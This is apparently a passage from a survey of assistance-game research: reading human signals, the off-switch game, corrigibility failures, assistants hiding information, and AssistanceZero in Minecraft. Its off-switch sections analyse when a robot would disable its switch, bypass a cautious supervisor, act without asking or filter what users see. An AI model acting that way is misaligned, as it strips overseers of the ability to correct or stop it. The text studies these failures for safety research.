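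### When one round is enough

The chain could go on, with a person who anticipates the pragmatic robot, a robot that anticipates that person, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that it can stop at the pragmatic robot in what they call action-separable games, which meet two conditions:

- Each goal has its own best action or actions for the pedagogic person, and none of them is also best for another goal.
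- Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal all along.

The person's first action then reveals the goal, and the team earns the full-information reward. No pair of policies can earn more, so neither player can gain by changing policy, and the pair is an optimal equilibrium for the rest of the task. The theorem assumes that the players make no mistakes. Checking its conditions requires going through every combination of goal, human action and robot action, and the block task has eight such combinations.

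This class is narrow. It excludes any game with more goals than actions the person can take, such as the office-supplies game, which has three actions and a continuous range of preferences. Signalling in that game can also reduce the person's reward, since a person with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 by making one of each item. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for later work the case where actions only partly reveal a goal.

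In their tests, they computed both robots' beliefs in the block task for a range of initial beliefs and levels of human reliability. As the person became more reliable, the literal robot's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's approached certainty, even from an initial belief of 0.01 if the person was reliable enough. The results confirm the algebra, but the tests had no human participants.

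### People who aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot can go wrong if the person isn't sending signals. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, reading a teacher literally or reading somebody who isn't teaching as if they were. They proved that in any game where both players receive the same payoff $U$,

$$U(\text{ped},\text{prag})\ge U(\text{ped},\text{lit})\ge U(\text{alone},\text{lit})\ge U(\text{alone},\text{prag}).$$

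The proof ranks the four pairings of person and robot in three steps. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as one who acts alone. A person who acts alone does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to that person. So a pragmatic robot with a person who acts alone never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

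The block task fits this ranking. If a quarter of people want the wide shape, as the robot believes, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic person** | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Person who acts alone** | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The 1.25 comes from people who want the L and start at the side, as half of them do when they act alone. The pragmatic robot then builds them the wide shape.

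When only some people teach, the pragmatic robot earns more on average if the share who teach is above $(1-3b)/(1-b)$, for any $b$ below 1/3. This threshold is a third at $b=0.25$ and 98% at $b=0.01$. The pragmatic robot is therefore most useful to people with unusual goals, and expecting to be taught is riskiest when those goals are rare.

In simulations by Malik and colleagues, the person's behavior affected success far more than the robot's expectations did. With four recipes and a pedagogic person who made no mistakes, a literal robot that expected no mistakes cooked the right meal every time, as did the pragmatic robots. When the person acted alone and made mistakes, robots that expected teaching succeeded 36% to 41% of the time, and literal ones 38% to 48%.

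In a pilot study, 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots, only one of which was pragmatic. The robots did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that didn't. Many said they behaved the same way with both, which suggests that people may teach without being asked, but the study doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with people who knew nothing about it.

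Milli and Dragan tested their argument on the coloured-tile routes that Ho and colleagues had collected. A robot saw each route and guessed which of eight reward functions was true. In line with the proof, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one when people were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its weaker result with people came from how real teachers differ from the model.

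Part of the explanation is that some people in the teaching group didn't teach much. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the model of somebody acting alone did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's barely changed. But at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

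### Better predictions can mean worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried giving the robot a more accurate model of people, in which each action is sometimes pedagogic and sometimes not. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

They also proved that a model can predict people's behavior better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want. In a kitchen version of their example, a robot has records of three people who wanted soup and six who wanted salad. One of the three waited on the first turn, as did two of the six, so an accurate model predicts that a third of each group waits. If the robot starts by treating the two dishes as equally likely, seeing someone wait doesn't change its estimate, and it gives each person who waited a 50% chance of wanting the dish they really wanted.

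If the robot instead has a worse model, in which two thirds of salad-makers wait, it becomes 67% sure of salad when someone waits. Salad is the true goal for two of the three people who waited. The joint probability the robot assigns to all nine true goals rises from 0.125 to about 0.148.

This works because the robot's initial belief was wrong. Salad was twice as common as soup in the records, and the error in the model partly cancelled the error in the belief. With a correct initial belief, an accurate model would give the best inferences on average. The proof is a reason to test a robot's inferences as well as its predictions, but it gives no reason to expect that more accurate models usually lead to worse inferences.

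Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Small errors in a model of human behaviour can be constructed to cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

### How far the 2026 reply goes

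Lazarski and Fernández Fisac briefly answer Milli and Dragan when discussing earlier work. They argue that even if a pragmatic robot's model of the person is wrong, it responds more to people's cues, which gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less overconfident than a literal one.

The point about control is right in the block task. Everybody gets an L with the literal robot, but a person can get either shape with the pragmatic robot, and somebody who wants the wide one gets 2 instead of 0 without trying to teach. Somebody who wanted an L and got the wide shape can also learn from the mistake and start on top next time, whereas practice with the literal robot never helps a person who wants the wide shape.

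The point about overconfidence is much weaker. When a person who acts alone puts a block at the side, the robot should assign the wide shape a probability of 0.4. The literal robot does this, but the pragmatic robot is certain of the wide shape. A robot that responds strongly to cues also does so when people acted for no particular reason.

So the reply gives a good reason to accept a lower average payoff in some cases, especially where people use the same robot often and its mistakes do little harm, but a poor reason to use a pragmatic robot with strangers who will meet it once. It also doesn't account for Milli and Dragan's experimental result that the pragmatic robot did no better even with people who were trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer no theorem or experiment on what happens when the model of the person is wrong. In many real tasks the robot could ask which shape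 the person wanted, but both cooking models assume that the person can't or won't say.

### Guessing what the robot believes

To correct a robot, a person has to know what it believes. Fisac and colleagues assumed that people can work this out from the robot's behaviour, and treated people's errors as noise. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives its simulated person an explicit estimate of the robot's belief, and that estimate can be wrong. This person is also noisily rational, as in the earlier model.

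The estimate comes from a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses and favouring those that fit what happens. The person starts with 100 guesses about the robot's belief. At each step, the person updates every guess as the robot would update its belief if that guess were right. The person then weights each guess by how likely it made the robot's latest action, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to the weights. Suppose half the guesses put the robot's belief that the person wants salad at 0.2 and half put it at 0.8, and the robot reaches for the spinach. If a robot would do this 10% of the time with the lower belief and 90% with the higher one, about 90 of the new guesses will be at 0.8. A person who wants soup then knows that the robot needs correcting.

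Li and colleagues tested this method in a cooking task and on a grid where the person and the robot collected rewards. They compared it with two versions of Malik and colleagues' method, one that assumes a perfectly rational person and one that allows for mistakes. They also compared it with a method that learns people's behaviour without an explicit model of it. In both tasks, the new method brought the robot closest to the person's true preferences. It also earned the highest average reward in the larger cooking tasks, which had eight or ten recipes.

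They then varied the person's reliability, $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$ the person acted so erratically that neither player's belief settled. At higher values, the person's estimate came to match the robot's actual belief, after about 260 steps at $\beta=1$, 140 at $\beta=5$ and 80 at $\beta=10$. But a person can know exactly what a robot believes while the robot is still wrong about what the person wants. The robot ended up surer of the true preference at $\beta=5$ than at $\beta=10$, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because highly rational people produce fewer teaching actions.

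The method stops assuming that people know the robot's belief, but only on the person's side. When the robot interprets an action, it still uses its own belief in place of the person's estimate of that belief, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. This substitution is least accurate at the start, when the person knows least about the robot and the robot has the most to learn. All the people were simulated, and they reasoned as the method assumes.

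Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, studied the same problem with real teachers. Thirty people placed cards one at a time into two bins to teach a virtual learner a hidden sorting rule. People tend to choose cards that fit the rule and neglect those that would eliminate alternatives, then assume the learner has understood. The learner in this study estimated what the teacher thought it had learned. When this differed from what it had actually learned, it told the teacher which part of the rule they seemed to be teaching and which alternative was still possible.

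After these messages, people chose significantly more informative cards than after two-part messages from learners without such a model. They also rated the feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the other learners. The effect on lesson length was less clear, since participants placed fewer cards than with one of the other learners but took about as long. Many said afterwards that they couldn't tell the learners apart.

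## A robot that can be switched off

A person can correct a robot's mistake only if the robot lets them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot in the block task short-term incorrigible, because some people can't get it to build the shape they want. Switching a robot off is the bluntest correction, but a robot with almost any goal has a reason to prevent it, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a robot in an assistance game, which is unsure what the person wants, would leave its off switch working.

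### Asking before acting

In their game, the robot is considering one action, which is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once without giving the person a say, for a payoff of $U$.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

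Both players receive the same payoff. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and presses the switch if $U$ is negative, so waiting pays $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as $U$ and at least as much as 0. The same must then hold on average:

$$\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]\ge\max(\mathbb E[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. The amount the robot gains by waiting is

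$$\Delta=\min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb E[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb E[-U\mid U<0]\big\}.$$

If the robot would otherwise act, it gains by avoiding the harm of bad actions, and if it would otherwise switch itself off, it gains the benefit of good ones. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth $8-2=6$ on average, while waiting is worth 8 because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

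Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never lowers a single decision maker's expected payoff. Here the information is the person's decision, which reveals whether $U$ is positive. A switch triggered at random would reveal nothing about $U$. If it were triggered half the time, waiting would be worth only 3, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

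### When the person makes mistakes

If the person judges correctly with probability $r$, waiting is worth

$$0.8\times10r-0.2\times10(1-r)=10r-2.$$

Waiting is worth more than 6, the value of acting, only if the probability $r$ that the human is right is above 0.8, which is also the probability that the robot would be right if it just acted. In general, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and waiting is worth $10(p+r-1)$, so waiting is better exactly when $r>p$. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only for somebody who is right more than 99% of the time.

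At $p=1$ the robot has no incentive to wait. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 10, the same as acting, and waiting for anyone else is worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that when the robot is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

Some mistakes cost more than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief and any pattern of errors. If the person allows good actions with probability $g$ and catches bad ones with probability $c$, waiting in the example is worth

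$$8g-2(1-c).$$

Waiting for the supervisor is still worthwhile if they allow every good action and catch only one bad action in ten, which gives an expected payoff of 6.2. The payoff drops to 5.33, too low to justify waiting, if they catch every bad action but also stop a third of the good ones. The robot therefore has more reason to bypass a cautious supervisor than a lax one, which is a problem because people usually want supervisors to be cautious.

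For a noisily rational person, and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. A correction is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on $U$. The second is the value corrections would lose if they did not depend on $U$.

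Waiting doesn't help in the researchers' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Only the car has a clear idea of what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less sure than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then sometimes defer when acting is better. If the robot in the example thought its action equally likely to be good or bad, it would defer to a person who is right 70% of the time and earn 5 on average, instead of the 6 it would earn by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

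### The price of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this drawback in a longer game. At every step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot treats each order as evidence about the weights, $\theta$.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of $\theta$ does at least as well in every round, on average, as a robot that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. The first robot can do better than the second only by disobeying. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows an order only when that order is the best available. It eventually gains most from the least rational people, although it takes longest to learn what they want.

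Some disobedience is desirable. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

These results depend on a correct model of the person, so the researchers also studied what happens when the model is wrong. For example, the robot may assume the wrong level of reliability for the person. This doesn't affect the actions of a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the $\theta$ that makes past orders most probable, with no prior belief about $\theta$. The error only rescales the inferred payoffs, so the best action stays the same. But it can change the actions of a robot that also uses a prior belief, because the assumed reliability determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

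Errors in the list of features did more harm. In simulations, a robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it would have with the right list, but still did better than blind obedience. A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. If a passenger tells the car to slow down because of travel sickness, but the car's list covers only speed and safety, the car is likely to treat the order as a mistake.

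Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot using the maximum likelihood estimate should follow almost any first order, because some value of $\theta$ can nearly always explain a single order. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its features are probably wrong, and it keeps obeying.

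### Beliefs that rule out the truth

The proof that waiting never hurts calculates expected value using the robot's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that relying on those beliefs defeats the purpose of an off switch, which people need most when the rest of the design has failed.

In Carey's main example, a robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, but there is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus:

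| | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$, so no order can change its choice. The error and $\theta=1$ occur together 5% of the time, and the person and robot then lose 50. Even with the best play in every other case, the average payoff is −1.05. Letting the person order a shutdown after the robot's choice but before the loss doesn't help, because the faulty robot still calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping.

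Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same failure. A robot could have the right formula but give $\theta=1$ a probability of zero. It would then value the risky action at 2 and dismiss every order to stop as a slip. More orders wouldn't help, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

If the designers instead program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it believes, the person can raise the average to 0.9 by ordering the safe action first, then ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. But if the faulty robot can avoid the point where the switch works, it does, and the average is negative again.

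Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a working robot switches itself off and does nothing useful. A reward equal to what the robot expected from carrying on removes its reason to resist an order to shut down. But the robot will then avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

The trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed wouldn't catch every such error either. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and has a single label for both. It sees the person repeatedly choose the good action, predicts the label perfectly, and passes the trial. But whenever it acts for itself, it performs the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never obeys an order to shut down.

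Carey concludes that the switch should depend on a small, separate module whose code engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid it. Carey thinks a CIRL robot could be built this way, and objects only to relying on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) rejects the use of a single objective. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class. In these environments, the agent can permanently replace its reward with a large constant, an option the off-switch game leaves out. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety rewards.

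### When the robot has nothing to gain by asking

The robot benefits from waiting because it expects to learn something useful. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

Whether a robot values learning depends on how it makes decisions. With a perfect judge, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives whatever $U$ is, so the robot doesn't have to average over outcomes to prefer it. But if the judge can make mistakes, the case for waiting relies on the robot maximising its expected payoff. A robot that ranked options by their worst outcome would score both acting and waiting at −10 and switching itself off at 0. It would switch itself off without asking, even if the person were right 99.9% of the time.

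Neth's other reason applies even to a robot that maximises its expected payoff. A tired or misinformed person may press the switch for reasons unrelated to what they want. A robot that expects this will treat their decision as weaker evidence, which has the same effect as a lower $r$.

A robot can also stop deferring because it has already learned enough, which critics call the problem of fully updated deference. In the running example, suppose the robot can find out whether the action is good without asking, perhaps by reading the person's messages. It can disable the switch, find out, and act only if the action is good. This earns 8, as much as waiting for a perfect judge and more than waiting for a less reliable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, since the person's decision is the only source of information about $U$ in their game.

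In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the robot learn about a person's preferences before it chooses. The person compares options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot fits a statistical model to the comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues again found that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. They also pointed out that comparisons can never fully reveal a person's payoffs, because any rescaling that keeps the options in the same order fits equally well. But this remaining uncertainty does little to stop the robot from interfering with its switch, because the robot needs only the order to choose between one known option and the status quo.

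Defenders of assistance games have several replies. One is that a robot that really knows better should sometimes disobey, as with the child in the car. Milli and colleagues take this as the long-term aim, but want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are much better. Another reply, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's preferences could still choose something disastrous if it lacked a key fact that the person had. A third is that designers can keep the robot's uncertainty realistic, for instance by giving the robot more features than it seems to need.

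The first reply works only if the robot's confidence is justified. A robot can be equally confident whether the $\theta$ it has settled on is right or wrong, and it will ignore the switch in either case. The problem of fully updated deference is therefore most serious when combined with Carey's, because a robot whose prior leaves out the truth can become certain of something false. The reply about facts is stronger, but it supports deference only while people know relevant things that the robot doesn't.

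### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL robot shuts down when it should, including that the robot knows what the person observes. In practice, the person and the robot usually each have information the other lacks.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what this changes with an example about deleting files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

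| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. With version 2.0 it is worth 2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

The robot does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. Legacy code earns 1 on average, and modern code earns 2.5, because the person agrees only if they have version 2.0. The overall average rises to 1.75. So even a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational person can do better by sometimes acting without asking that person.

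Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can make the decision alone without reducing the expected payoff. The robot can therefore always defer if the person is that player, as in the original game, or if the robot can tell the person everything it has seen. It never has to defer if it is that player itself, or if the person can tell it everything. These results are close to a formal version of the objection from full information.

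Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the robot ask less. In another version of the game there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the robot should run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3. Because the robot asks only about code B, the person can infer from a question that the robot has code B, then safely agree if they have version 1.1 or refuse if they have 1.0.

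The researchers found similar reversals when they gave the robot less information or let it send more messages. In one family of games, a robot that always asks will almost never do so if it can send just one more message. Some of the reversals occur even when the person ignores what the robot's question reveals, so those reversals don't depend on people reading questions as signals.

All these plans maximise the person's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the person may still be bad, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. A robot that runs code without asking could achieve a high payoff while going against the person's fuller preferences, and nobody would be in a position to stop it.

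Their model also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. Earlier work by Freedman and Gleave found that the main results of the original game require this assumption. In the example with payoffs of 10 and −10, waiting for a perfect judge gains 2, so the robot stops asking if each question takes time and attention worth more than 2.

### Assistants that hide information

A robot can also take a decision away from somebody by changing what they see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons why an assistant might do this even if it perfectly shares the person's goals.

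The first reason for an assistant to hide information is that it has private information it can't communicate. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the rest of the system. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is hide the versions that won't work. Emmons and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to hide anything if it has no private information or can freely tell the person what it knows.

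Whether hiding versions leaves the person less informed depends on what they know about the assistant. A person who knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense, where the person knows the assistant's whole policy and uses it to interpret what they see.

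The second reason is to learn what the person wants. In the paper's example, a person is choosing between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, which they care little about. The assistant will later have to choose between a computer built for graphics chips and one built for ordinary processors, and the person cares a lot about that difference. By making the first choice look like the second, the assistant learns the preference it needs. The person could instead use the first choice as a code for their preference in the second, but few people would think of doing so. If the two can talk freely, the assistant does not need to disguise the choice.

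The third reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values. From a summary, the person learns only which setting is better, and so expects the better one to be worth 4. With a reliability of $\beta=1$, a noisily rational person earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant should show the summary.

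Emmons and colleagues say the manual does worse because it is more complicated and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include its length or difficulty. In this model, the manual does worse only because people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. The example shows what an assistant would do if it believed the model, but it is weak evidence that real people choose better with less information.

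The researchers also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes. The person could see the first attribute of every product, and the assistant could see the second for some of them. The assistant could hide products, but the person then couldn't use what they knew about the hidden ones. The more the assistant knew that the person didn't, the more products it was worth hiding. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, which amounted to choosing for them.

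This makes an off switch harder to rely on, because a person decides whether to press it based on what they can see. Someone looking at a shortened list can't tell whether the assistant removed the bad options or the ones that would have made them stop it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they are hiding something and let users override it.

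## Assistance games in Minecraft and leader-follower training of language models

The off-switch examples have only a few outcomes, so they can be solved by hand. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger assistance game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. There are about $10^{400}$ possible houses, and only the person knows which one they are building. Other researchers have used leader-follower games to train language models, but in some of those games neither player is the person the model serves.

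### A house that only the builder can see

The game takes place on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does.

The reward parameter θ is the finished house. If $d(s,\theta)$ is the number of placements and removals that would turn the current blocks $s$ into that house, both players receive

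$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

when the blocks change from $s$ to $s'$. A correct placement or removal earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whoever made it.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person and looked for the assistant's best response to it, rather than solving for both players' policies. Fixing the model turns the game into a POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state. It also means that the model of the person doesn't learn to teach better as the assistant improves.

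They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, but the assistant built none of the house. If its guess about a block is right with probability $p$, placing the block is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. An assistant that can't yet predict the house therefore does best by building nothing. The shared reward is also a noisy signal because much of it comes from the person's actions.

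With two changes to its training, the assistant built 7% of the house. One change gave it extra training in placing the right blocks. The other rewarded it only for its own actions, and the researchers warn that this change no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. An assistant rewarded this way may get more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

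### Predicting first, then planning

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the position after each move and who has won. In the building game, however, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant can't see.

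AssistanceZero's network fills these gaps. From the history of the game so far, $h$, it produces four outputs:

- A probability for each action the assistant could take.
- An estimate of the total future reward.
- A probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house.
- A probability for each action the person could take next.

The search starts from the current position and simulates many possible continuations. At each step it picks an assistant action that has done well in earlier simulations, or one that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. It then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, works out the resulting history $h'$, and averages the reward over the possible houses:

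$$\hat R(h,a_H,a_R)=\sum_\theta R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h').$$

When the search reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward and credits the total to the actions that led there.

The program doesn't have to list $10^{400}$ houses, because each placement changes only one position. If the network gives wooden planks a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing planks there is worth $0.8-0.2=0.6$. If the probability is 0.4, placing them is worth $0.4-0.6=-0.2$, so the assistant should work elsewhere until the person's actions make it clearer which house they want.

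In training, the true house and the person's actual actions are available afterwards, so the network can learn from its prediction errors. It also learns to choose the actions that the search chose. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the results on 1,000 games with a simulated person and houses that the assistant had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by the assistant |
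|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning the search off after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

### Modelling the builder

A best response to a bad model of people may be a bad response to people. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of them, an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped. They then compared eight models of the builder, including these four:

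| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with tree search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to what people did. These figures are for people building alone. The PPO model had a bonus for random behaviour that makes it approximate a noisily rational person, which is how assistance games usually model people. It predicted people's actions worst of the eight models. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding tree search made it build at about the speed of real people, and the researchers used this version to train their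 final assistant.

### Tests against imitation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the AssistanceZero assistant with two others trained in ways that resemble language model training. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second started from the first and was trained to imitate the experienced helper through supervised fine-tuning. With the simulated builder, these two assistants built 2% and 3% of the house, while the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% and reduced the builder's placements and removals from 245 to 179.

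The fine-tuned assistant could only imitate the helper's recorded sessions, whereas AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as its designers liked. The researchers also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. They thought people would struggle to judge single actions, such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, the method they are meant to replace.

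Sixteen people then built a house five times each, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer placements and removals than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections, because after somebody broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

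Most requests to a language model are less well defined than this house-building task. The participants had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds. The assistant also knew the form of the reward and had trained on similar houses.

### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating chat messages as the actions of an assistance game. A written description of a task would serve as θ. One language model would be given the task and play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the user, since the judge would check its work against the real task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the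 user.

Later work has taken up parts of this plan. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a conversational assistance game and note that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses about the user's meaning and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to estimate whether asking a question is worth more than acting.

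Suppose the assistant is 70% sure what a user means. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant has only one chance to act, acting without asking is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a mistake, which also subtracts 0.1, acting first is worth $0.7+0.3\times0.9=0.97$, so the assistant shouldn't ask. But if the mistake does damage that subtracts 1 before the user can correct it, the value of acting first falls to 0.67 and asking is better again.

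In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples of, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more computation. All the users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real people an important next step.

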